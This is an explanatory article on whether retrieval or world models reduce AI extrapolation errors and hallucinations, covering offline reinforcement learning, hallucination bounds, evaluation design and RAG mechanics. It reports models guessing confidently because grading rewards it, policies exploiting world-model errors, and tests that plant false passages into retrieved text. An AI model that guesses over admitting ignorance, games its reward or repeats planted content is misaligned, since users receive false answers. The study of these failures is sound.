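# Whether grounding AI systems in a world model or knowledge base reduces extrapolation errors

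## What extrapolation errors are and how grounding is meant to prevent them

A machine-learning system learns patterns from training data and applies them to new cases. The patterns usually hold when a new case resembles that data. When a case is unlike that data, the system still produces an output, and a wrong output may look just like a correct one. Grounding, one proposed remedy, makes the output depend on a source of information about the world that people can check separately, such as a document collection or a model of how a robot's body moves.

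Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three popular chatbots each gave a different title for his doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

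The other failure concerns an agent, a program that chooses actions. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained an agent to control a simulated hopping robot using only a million recorded steps by an expert controller, so the agent could not try any moves itself. It soon favoured moves that the expert did not make, because it greatly overestimated their value, and it never learned the task.

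Both mistakes are extrapolation errors, which arise when a system applies a learned pattern to a case its training data did not cover. The chatbots' training text contained many dates and dissertation titles, so their answers had the right form. The expert's record linked certain moves to good results, and the agent applied that link to moves outside the record. A chatbot that repeats a popular misconception from its training text makes a different mistake, because the data covered the case but was wrong.

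### How one untried action distorts an agent's estimates

The term has a narrower technical meaning in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in some state (for the robot, its posture and speed), takes an action (a push at a joint) and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, but later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward one step away counts γ times its size, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. The value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

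Many methods learn these values from single recorded steps. Each record holds a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and the method repeatedly applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

The rule uses the current estimate for the next state, s′, so the agent doesn't have to play every episode to its end. But it takes the highest estimate over all actions in s′, including actions that appear nowhere in the data. When one of those has the highest estimate, the rule uses a guess to update the value of an action that the data does cover. The guesses can be too high or too low, but taking the highest estimate selects the ones that are too high.

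An agent that can act in its environment corrects its estimate of an overrated action by trying the action and recording a poor result. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of records, so it can't make this correction. Fujimoto and colleagues called the resulting unrealistic values for unseen state-action pairs "extrapolation error".

They include a toy example small enough to work through by hand. There are two states, A on the left and B on the right, and two actions, left and right. Moving right from A pays 1 and everything else pays 0. Moving right from B runs into a wall. The best policy shuttles back and forth, and the data holds one record of each half of the trip: right from A, and left from B. Since the learner has a single example of "right", it gives that action the same value in B as in A. With γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at 0, the update rule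 produces these values:

| Round of updates | Right from A (in the data) | Right from B (untried, copied from A) | Left from B (in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 6.51 | 5.51 |
| In the long run | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| True value under the best policy | 5.26 | 4.26 | 4.74 |

The update for moving right from A uses the invented value in the third column. That raises the copy at B, which enters the next update, and the inflation also reaches the last column through A. The agent at B ends up comparing 10 with 9, so it moves right into the wall and earns nothing from then on. Barring untried actions from the update fixes only part of the problem. The two recorded actions then settle at their true values, 5.26 and 4.74, but the agent at B still compares the copied 5.26 with 4.74 and picks the wall.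 This second version is the one Fujimoto and colleagues work out. It shows that an agent can value every action in its data correctly and still act badly if its policy can choose actions outside the data.

Discounting caps the inflation in this example, but a neural network generalises less neatly, and its estimates can grow without settling. Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard algorithm on the hopping robot with three sets of data: a large, deliberately varied one, the expert's record, and a shared one. Two agents with the same algorithm learned side by side from the shared set, differing only in that one of them chose the actions that went into it. The other did much worse in every trial. On two much simpler tasks, where 5,000 randomly chosen steps were enough to sample the possibilities, the same algorithm learned successfully from fixed data. Success therefore depends on coverage,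 meaning how well the data samples the states and actions that will matter in use. The problem also extends beyond robots with continuous movements. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that on Atari video games, the existing methods, when trained on fixed data, did worse than the policy that had collected it.

To prevent extrapolation errors, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed an algorithm that considers only actions similar to those in the data. It matched or beat the policy that collected the data in all their tests. They also proved that in an environment without randomness, a policy that keeps to recorded steps has no extrapolation error. But because the algorithm avoids unfamiliar actions without learning anything about them, it can't find a better action far from the data. Grounding is more ambitious because it is meant to provide information about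 unfamiliar cases.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

For a language model, the parallel question is how often it must state falsehoods about matters its training text never mentioned. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a lower limit on this rate for arbitrary facts, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday, which can't be worked out from a rule. The limit does not apply to systematic facts such as 572 < 120523.

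The argument starts from an old statistical estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 birthday notices in a body of text are about people who appear in it just once. Then about 20% of further notices from the same source will be about people who do not appear in it at all. The facts seen once are used here to estimate how often new facts will come up, and the model may recall the ones it saw once perfectly well.

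A calibrated language model gives statements probabilities that match how often they occur, just as it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text, pushes towards calibration because a miscalibrated model can improve its score by rescaling its probabilities. A calibrated model therefore has to give roughly 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It cannot tell which of those are true, and each person has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false birthdays.

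In full, the bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training text, for a text of n documents:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the text is large. Kalai and Vempala assume training text without any errors, so the result does not depend on bad data. They also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and equally likely on average to appear in further text. Without this last assumption, the bound weakens as the training text grows, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that it becomes uninformative once the text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

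The miscalibration term matters in practice because a miscalibrated model can have a lower error rate than the bound implies for a calibrated one. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately miscalibrated a model so that it concentrated its probability on facts it had learned well, and its rate of false statements fell. Training after pretraining also makes models less calibrated. The bound therefore describes a raw text predictor and does not set a minimum error rate for a finished product.

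The bound also leaves some familiar errors unexplained, such as invented titles of books and articles. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times in a large body of text, and the bound gives no reason for a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause, because a network must store titles in the same parameters as everything else it learns. They conclude that consulting a database of facts at answer time is justified even if the database comes entirely from the training text. Grounding could thus supply facts that a model can't reliably recall from its trained weights alone (its parametric memory), either because they were never in the training data or because the network stored them badly.

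### Why later training does not remove the errors

A hallucination is fluent output that is false with respect to a stated reference, such as the real world or a document. Hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can escape the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They attribute the hallucinations of real models to the way developers grade them.

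Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Guessing a random birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while declining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

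Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. In a 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this on four leading models of late 2025. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated the scoring rule, answering twice in this way raised every model's score at every penalty tested.

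The experiment is good evidence that a developer who selects for accuracy has a reason to reject a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence about the cause of today's errors, because it varied the instructions and scoring but not the training. It is still unknown how much hallucination would disappear if the main tests changed.

The argument also applies to grounded systems. When a search turns up nothing useful, guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance, so a system can keep guessing even after a developer adds a search engine. Any test of grounding therefore has to count abstentions separately from errors.

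### Supplying a fact and computing a consequence

Grounding could reduce extrapolation errors by two routes, and they suit different kinds of question.

One way grounding is meant to prevent extrapolation errors is by supplying the missing fact. A knowledge base is an external store of documents or structured facts that a system consults when it answers. Retrieval is the step that searches the store for material relevant to the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then answers from what the search finds. If the question is Adam Kalai's birthday, a model that never learned the date can read it from a retrieved page. The statistical argument for hallucination then no longer applies. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a text it has been given, because a checker could compare the answer with the text and discard mismatches.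 Models still contradict such texts, either by misreading them or by relying on what they learned in training instead, but better engineering can address those failures.

The other approach is to compute a consequence instead of guessing it. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The models didn't need a document to answer correctly, since the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. An agent can compute consequences with a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next given the present state and an action. This lets the agent predict the result of an action before taking it, and chain predictions to see where a whole plan leads.

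With a world model that includes the wall, the agent in the two-state example would calculate the true value of moving right from B, 4.26, and turn back to A. But someone would have to add the wall, because a world model learned from the same two records has no information about it. Such a model could well predict that moving right gives a reward of 1 everywhere, because it did in the only record of that move, and the extrapolation would then be in the model's predictions instead of the value estimates.

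Using a world model can still be worthwhile. People can check a one-step prediction against a recorded step, whereas a value sums up a whole future under a particular policy. The way objects move may also carry over to new situations better than long-run values do, though this has to be tested. However, a policy may learn to seek out situations where the world model errs in its favour, a failure known as model exploitation.

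### Choosing a reference before counting errors

Researchers have to decide what counts as false before they can measure whether either route works. Suppose a prompt includes the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street," and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who studies general knowledge would call it correct.

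Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, use this case to argue that the rival definitions share a structure. Each includes a reference that determines what is true, such as the supplied text, the real world or the current state of a web page. Each also includes a view, which is the part of the reference that the model can observe, and a conflict policy for deciding which source prevails when two disagree. Once these are specified, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. Claims that the reference neither confirms nor refutes do not count. They summarise hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that the user can observe. Their term for the reference, "reference world model", can be confused with the world model that an agent uses for prediction, which is learned and can be wrong, whereas the reference is correct by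 stipulation.

The scheme suggests that retrieval, which works by widening the view, will have uneven benefits. It should help most where the reference consists of separate facts in documents. It should help little where the answer depends on the state of a running program or on how an environment responds to an action, and no search will settle whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. This is only an argument, but a test by much the same group is consistent with it. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses small simulated worlds in which software tracks every fact and can mark answers automatically. In grid-like rooms with doors, fire and floods, GPT-5.5 erred on 0.4% of questions about what was directly in view and 25.3% of questions about causes and effects. Claude Opus 4.6 erred on 3.7% and 20.1%, and extra reasoning time made its cause-and-effect answers slightly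 worse. Stronger models have come out since that test in May 2026, so error rates may now be lower. The contrast is still informative because these models had the relevant observations but failed to work out what followed from them.

The definition excludes some errors by design. If a web page has only two buttons, one to confirm a payment and one to cancel it, an agent that reports clicking a "Submit" button has hallucinated. An agent that reads the page correctly but presses the wrong button has made a planning error, and one that ignores its instructions has made another kind of error. Extrapolation errors and hallucinations overlap but are not the same. A chatbot that repeats a falsehood from its training text hallucinates, with the real world as reference, but does not extrapolate, while the hopping robot's agent extrapolates but makes no claim that a user could mark as false.

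Liu and colleagues also exclude incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded that. This exclusion appears to conflict with their formal definition, which counts every false claim regardless of its cause, including a wrong birthday guessed for a possible point. An evaluator can apply the formal definition with only the answer and the reference, but would need evidence about the model's internal state to apply the exclusion as well.

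## Designing a test of whether grounding reduces errors

To find out whether grounding reduces errors, an evaluator runs the same system with and without the outside source and compares the mistakes. The evaluator chooses a reference for what is true, selects cases inside and outside what the training data covers, runs versions of the system (the arms of the test) that differ in only one respect, scores the outputs, and computes how much of the difference could be due to chance. It is best to settle the reference, the cases and the scoring rule before seeing any results, because each can change the conclusion.

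### Fixing the reference

A retrieval test needs a rule for cases where a retrieved document contradicts the real world. A test for extrapolation errors should normally score answers against the real world, since otherwise a system that copies a false document would be marked correct. Claims that the reference can't settle don't count as errors. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article describes Freedonia as a fictional country with no capital, so an invented capital is an error but an invented population is not. Hedged answers also need a rule, because "X is probably true" is a different claim from "X is true".

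For an agent, the reference is the reward it collects in the real environment or in a simulator that stands in for it. The reward predicted by a learned world model is unsuitable because it would hide cases where the agent exploits the model's errors.

### Choosing cases inside and outside the training coverage

Developers often keep their training text secret, so an evaluator usually has to estimate what it covered. One way is to ask the questions closed-book, so that the model can use only what it learned in training. *When Context Misleads* (2026) did this with five models, which answered 73.0% to 92.8% of the questions correctly on the CounterFact question set but only 39.4% to 61.2% on ConflictBank. Training text also tends to cover more of a question set as the set ages. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point to MuSiQue, a 2021 set whose designers meant its questions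 to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Without any documents, the newer model Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26% on a measure of word overlap with the right answers.

To avoid the problem, Gu and colleagues take a network of linked facts and write two matching sets of documents from it, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Each question then has a familiar and an unfamiliar version that require the same chain of reasoning. Models did better on the familiar versions, and retrieval narrowed the gap but did not close it.

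If grounding reduces extrapolation errors in particular, it should remove more errors from the unfamiliar version than from the familiar one. However, renaming hides only facts about named people and places, and leaves general knowledge intact, such as that hospitals employ doctors. With an agent, the evaluator can often control coverage directly, for example by withholding all records from one part of the environment and starting some test episodes there.

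### Matched arms for retrieval

A full retrieval test has four arms:

| Arm | What the model receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question alone | Shows what the model can do from memory |
| Normal retrieval | The question and whatever the search finds | Shows the effect of the whole system |
| Hand-picked correct evidence | The question and passages that contain the answer | Shows which errors remain when the search cannot fail |
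| Irrelevant evidence | The question and true passages on other topics | Shows the effect of adding text that does not help |

Larger comparisons of models with and without search usually have only the first two arms, so they can't show whether a remaining error came from the search or from the reading. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, includes the third arm. It gave several models the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions about mothers and newborns, so any contradiction or unsupported addition had to come from the model that wrote the answer. The passages in this arm must contain enough information for a definite answer (sufficient context), or the test again can't separate search errors from reading errors.

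The arms should share the same model, questions, instructions and scoring. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve everything relevant. The three arms with evidence should therefore receive similar amounts of text. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) matches the amounts by giving each search method as many passages as the hand-picked set contains, and also caps answer length.

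*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) is an example of partial matching. Both arms used the same 50 questions, prompts and models, but one received every article with the needed evidence plus 20 distractors, while the other had to search 609 articles. The paper warns that the gap between them measures the performance lost to the whole search set-up, not an advantage of one method on equal material.

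Differences in instructions between arms are easy to overlook because each arm seems to need its own. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, planted a false answer in a passage and varied only the instruction. The strict version told models to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they looked mistaken, and the soft version let models prefer what they already knew. Averaged over fifteen systems, models replaced a correct closed-book answer with the planted one 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points more often under the strict version, depending on the question set. On one set, TriviaQA, the same change in wording shifted average accuracy with unaltered passages by at most half a percentage point in each of three groups of models. A test with only unaltered passages could therefore miss the effect of the wording.

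One remedy is to let the model use its own knowledge in every arm. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a retrieval prompt that tells the model to use its own knowledge if the documents don't help, and a closed-book prompt that asks it to answer from that knowledge. Neither prompt mentions abstention. A test of hallucination should give the model the option to abstain, worded the same way in every arm.

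### Matched arms for agents

For agents, the three arms are a method without a world model, a comparable method with a learned model, and that second method with the true simulator replacing the learned model. All three need the same data, either the same file if they learn from fixed records or the same number of steps in the real environment if they gather their own experience.

Comparing the first two arms shows whether the learned model helps, and comparing the last two shows how much its prediction errors hurt performance. The simulator has information about unfamiliar actions that the data lacks, so its arm indicates what a better model could add. That arm is not always an upper limit. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that some existing methods fail when the true simulator replaces the learned model.

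Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, ran all three arms (a learned model, the simulator itself and no model) on five simulated control tasks. Their methods use a model to look a few steps ahead when estimating values. Agents with the learned model and agents with the simulator often performed similarly, and a method that reused recorded experience without any model did about as well as the learned model. Without the simulator arm, a researcher could easily have blamed the small benefit on inaccurate predictions. However, these agents could try actions for themselves, so the study provides little evidence about errors on actions that an agent cannot test. Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, instead collected one fixed dataset on five tasks and compared planning with models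 learned from it against planning with the simulator.

An agent can collect little reward for reasons other than extrapolation error, so a more direct measure is the agent's value estimate for an action minus the discounted reward it then collects. In the two-state example, the agent at B expects 10 from moving right and collects 0, an overestimate of 10. Reporting this gap separately for actions inside and outside the data shows whether the world model helps for actions outside the data, where extrapolation errors occur.

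### Counting right, wrong and abstained answers separately

Accuracy alone can hide a large difference in errors, as with the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, and grounding can change all three counts at once. Suppose 1,000 questions give these results:

| | Without grounding | With grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 750 |
| Wrong | 100 | 150 |
| Abstained | 500 | 100 |
| Errors per question | 10% | 15% |
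| Errors per attempted answer | 20% | 16.7% |

The grounded system is more reliable when it answers, but it answers so much more often that its users see more false statements. By the formulas in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), errors per question equal the share of questions attempted times the errors per attempted answer. This gives 50% × 20% = 10% without grounding and 90% × 16.7% = 15% with it.

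A third measure makes the grounded system look far worse. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not get fully right. On the counts above, this rate rises from 100/600, or 16.7%, to 150/250, or 60%, mainly because grounding has turned many abstentions into right answers. Yet their main index, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, doubles from 30 to 60. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a reported change in "hallucination rate".

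The choice between the systems depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the penalty scoring of Kalai and colleagues, which deducts L points for each wrong answer, the system scores 400 − 100L without grounding and 750 − 150L with it. The grounded system scores higher if L is below 7 and lower if L is above 7. A penalty of 7 suits a user who wants an answer only if it is at least 87.5% likely to be right.

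These totals still don't show whether grounding corrected any errors. It may have left all 500 original answers unchanged, including the 100 wrong ones, and answered 400 more questions, with 350 right and 50 wrong. Or it could have corrected all 100 mistakes and made 150 new ones on other questions. The totals would be the same in both cases. The evaluator therefore has to compare the arms question by question and count the wrong answers that became right, the wrong answers that became abstentions, and the new errors.

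### Faithful answers and factual answers

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the evidence supplied, and factual if it is true in the real world. *FaithBench* (2024) illustrates the difference with a passage stating that water has a smell. The same subject can fill all four combinations:

| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The passage states that water has no smell; the answer is "Water is odourless." | The passage states that water has a smell; the answer is "Water has a smell." |
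| **Unfaithful** | The passage states that water has a smell; the answer is "Water is odourless." | The passage states that water has no smell; the answer is "Water has a smell." |

A faithfulness score alone would be high for the answer at top right and low for the one at bottom left. True but unfaithful answers may be rare in some settings. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that only 6.6% of one summarising system's additions to its source were factual. Current models contain much more factual knowledge, so that share may not apply to them.

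An answer can be true and agree with the passage without depending on it, because the model may have learned the same information in training. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that up to 57% of citations lacked genuine reliance on the cited document. They call this reliance "faithfulness", which is a stricter standard than agreement. Grounding means that the output depends on the source, so a test of it should alter the passage and check whether the answer changes.

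### Computing intervals

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a sample from a larger set of possible questions. For an error rate p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

In the worked example, this gives an increase of 5.0 points in errors per question, with an interval from 2.1 to 7.9. Errors per attempted answer fall by 3.3 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 7.6 to a rise of 0.9. The test therefore gives stronger evidence that grounding increases errors per question than that it reduces errors per attempted answer. By the same formula, an evaluator would need about 3,350 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the 3.3-point fall.

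Miller recommends comparing the arms question by question, which usually gives a narrower interval. If 70 questions were wrong in both arms, grounding would have removed 30 errors and added 80. The interval for the increase in errors per question would then narrow to 3.0–7.0 points.

Related questions, such as several about one passage, are not independent. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. A common remedy is to resample whole groups of related questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples groups of paraphrases of the same question, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) offers paired and grouped calculations. For agents, the independent unit is a complete training run, so a thousand episodes with one trained agent count as one run. Palenicek and colleagues used nine runs for each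 setting.

Small tests need different formulas for confidence intervals. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the standard interval has zero width. Intervals computed by resampling the questions were also unreliable in small tests, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

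### Fasolino's study as a case in controls

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, ran three of the four retrieval arms, without the one for hand-picked evidence. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. It received three passages per question from a collection of fact-checking sentences, to which Fasolino had added ten passages of his own. Each arm had 147 runs. The wrong answers below follow by subtraction:

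| Arm | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 83.7% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Normal retrieval, clean text | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Irrelevant text | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Fasolino stresses that the model was more accurate without any retrieved text. But retrieval reduced the number of false answers.

The instructions differed between arms. In the closed-book arm, the model had to answer from memory. In the other two, it had to use only the passages and otherwise reply "Not enough information". When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers in the closed-book arm but abstained when the search missed the fact. The model also abstained every time it was given irrelevant text, but it was following its instructions, so this result can't show whether irrelevant text would distract a model that was free to use its memory.

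Fasolino acknowledges the mismatch but says the direction of the accuracy result does not depend on it. That is doubtful, because the model abstained on 12.2% of runs with clean text, about twice the six-point gap in accuracy. Letting it use memory on those runs could have reversed the result.

Fasolino also altered passages after retrieval by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. The table groups the runs by how many of the three passages the software actually changed:

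| Passages altered | Previously right answers lost | Answers repeating a planted value | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The answers clearly depended on the passages. But when the model lost an answer, it often abstained, and it repeated planted values less often with three altered passages than with two. Abstaining did not prove that the model had rejected the planted value, since 57.6% of the answers that repeated one also declined to commit. The model repeated 15.2% of swapped names and numbers but only 1.1% of inserted negations, which are harder to detect automatically.

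These results replace an earlier version of the study, from which Fasolino withdrew four claims:

- **The clean baseline.** A rounding rule always altered at least one passage, so the supposedly clean condition contained a falsehood. Some of its answers placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. The new software checks that the two prompts are identical when no alteration is due.
- **The headline fall in accuracy.** The drop from 77.9% to 43.5% mixed the effect of the alterations with an existing difference between the arms.
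- **The ranking of alterations.** Name swaps had seemed the most harmful. But the methods made different numbers of changes: when asked to alter all three passages, the number-swapping rule managed it only 6% of the time.
- **The fall in unsupported answers.** The score counted every abstention as supported, so it improved as the model abstained more. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 28.9% to 12.2% overall, but only from 33.1% to 25.4% among the answers that committed to something.

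The new study is still small, with one 8-billion-parameter model and 37 distinct questions, some of them repeated. The scores for closed-book answering and clean retrieval differ by 9 of 147 runs. Fasolino rightly resamples the questions instead of the runs to compute confidence intervals, but based on simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, such intervals are likely too narrow with so few questions. A Wilson interval for 31 correct answers out of 37, close to the closed-book score, runs from 69% to 92%. The questions are also about well-known people and places, and the model answered most of them correctly without retrieval, so the study can't show how retrieval affects errors on facts missing from the training data.

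## Tying a language model's answers to retrieved documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages found by a search. One of the paper's test questions, "Who is the President of Peru?", is a useful example because the right answer changed in 2018.

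### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a developer splits the documents into passages, because a short passage can match a question more closely than a whole article can, and more short passages fit into the model's input. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million blocks of 100 words. Splitting can also separate a sentence from the context it needs. For example, "He was sworn in the same day" doesn't help if the president's name is at the end of the previous block.

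A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Training has moved the embedding of a question closer to those of passages that answer it. The passage embeddings go into an index, a data structure that finds close matches without comparing the question with all 21 million passages.

A second encoder turns the question about Peru into an embedding too. The search scores each passage by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the results, then returns the passages with the highest scores. Keyword search, an older alternative, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. When Lewis and colleagues switched to keyword search, accuracy on Natural Questions, a standard question set, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, keyword search did slightly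 better (75.1% against 74.5%), perhaps because those claims centre on names. A developer can also run both searches and merge the results.

The two encoders process the question and each passage separately, so the score can miss how they relate. A passage about Peru's previous president may score almost as high as one about the current president. A reranker takes the question and one passage as a single input and scores the pair. Shuster, Poff and colleagues explain in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) that this gives the best rankings but would take far too long on millions of passages, so developers apply it only to the first search's top results. A reranker isn't essential, since Lewis and colleagues left it out and still scored higher on Natural Questions than an earlier system that had one (44.5% against 41.5%).

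Next, the software adds the selected passages to the question and sends both to the language model as a prompt. In a chat assistant, the prompt also contains the developer's instructions, such as whether the model may use its own knowledge. The model writes the answer and, if instructed to, cites a source for each claim. In many systems, the model generates citations the same way as the rest of the answer, so they can also be wrong.

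A failure at any step can spoil the answer. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* lists three examples from news questions: the question contains a wrong name, the retrieved document lacks the necessary fact, or the document is in a language the model had little training on.

### How the passages enter the probability of an answer

Lewis and colleagues treat the choice of passage as uncertain. Let x be the question, z a retrieved passage, and y an answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on. The first version of their model, RAG-Sequence, gives the answer this probability:

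p(y given x) ≈ Σ over retrieved passages z of [ p(z given x) × Π over tokens i of p(yᵢ given x, z and the earlier tokens) ].

The first factor, p(z given x), is the passage's weight. It is proportional to e raised to the power of the passage's search score, so a passage that scores one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. The product is the probability that the language model would write the whole answer if it had only that passage. The formula averages these probabilities across the passages, using the weights.

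Suppose the search returns three passages for the question about Peru. The scores and probabilities here are invented:

| Passage | Search score | Weight | Probability of "Martín Vizcarra" | Probability of "Pedro Pablo Kuczynski" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vizcarra became president in March 2018 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The powers of the office, with a list of holders | 11 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
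| Kuczynski won the 2016 election | 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.75 | 0.16 |

The system answers "Martín Vizcarra", which was correct in December 2018. If the search had found only the third passage, the same language model would have given the wrong name with a probability of 0.85.

Lewis and colleagues tested this dependence on the source with questions about 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They ran the same trained model with a Wikipedia index from each date. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the indexes swapped, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Replacing the documents therefore changed the model's answers without further training.

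The second version, RAG-Token, reverses the order of the two operations:

p(y given x) ≈ Π over tokens i of [ Σ over retrieved passages z of p(z given x) × p(yᵢ given x, z and the earlier tokens) ].

The model averages over the retrieved passages again at every token, so one sentence can draw on several of them. Asked to write a quiz clue about Hemingway, the model relied on one passage when it began the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, it no longer relied mainly on any one passage. The language model could also complete "The Sun" to the full title without retrieval, so the passages had prompted the model to recall a title it already stored. Stored knowledge also helped on Natural Questions, where the system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

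Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the language model to make the known right answers more probable. Training automatically gave more weight to passages that made the right answer more likely, so they did not have to label which passage to retrieve. They left the passage embeddings fixed because changing them would have meant repeatedly rebuilding the index.

Many current systems put all the passages into one prompt instead of using the weighted average. The model can then compare the passages directly, but no explicit weight shows how much each one contributed to the answer.

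### Text, databases and knowledge graphs

Besides a collection of text, a knowledge base can be a database, which stores facts in tables, or a knowledge graph, which stores them as links between things, such as "Vizcarra – succeeded – Kuczynski". With either of these, the model has to turn the question into a formal query instead of a search.

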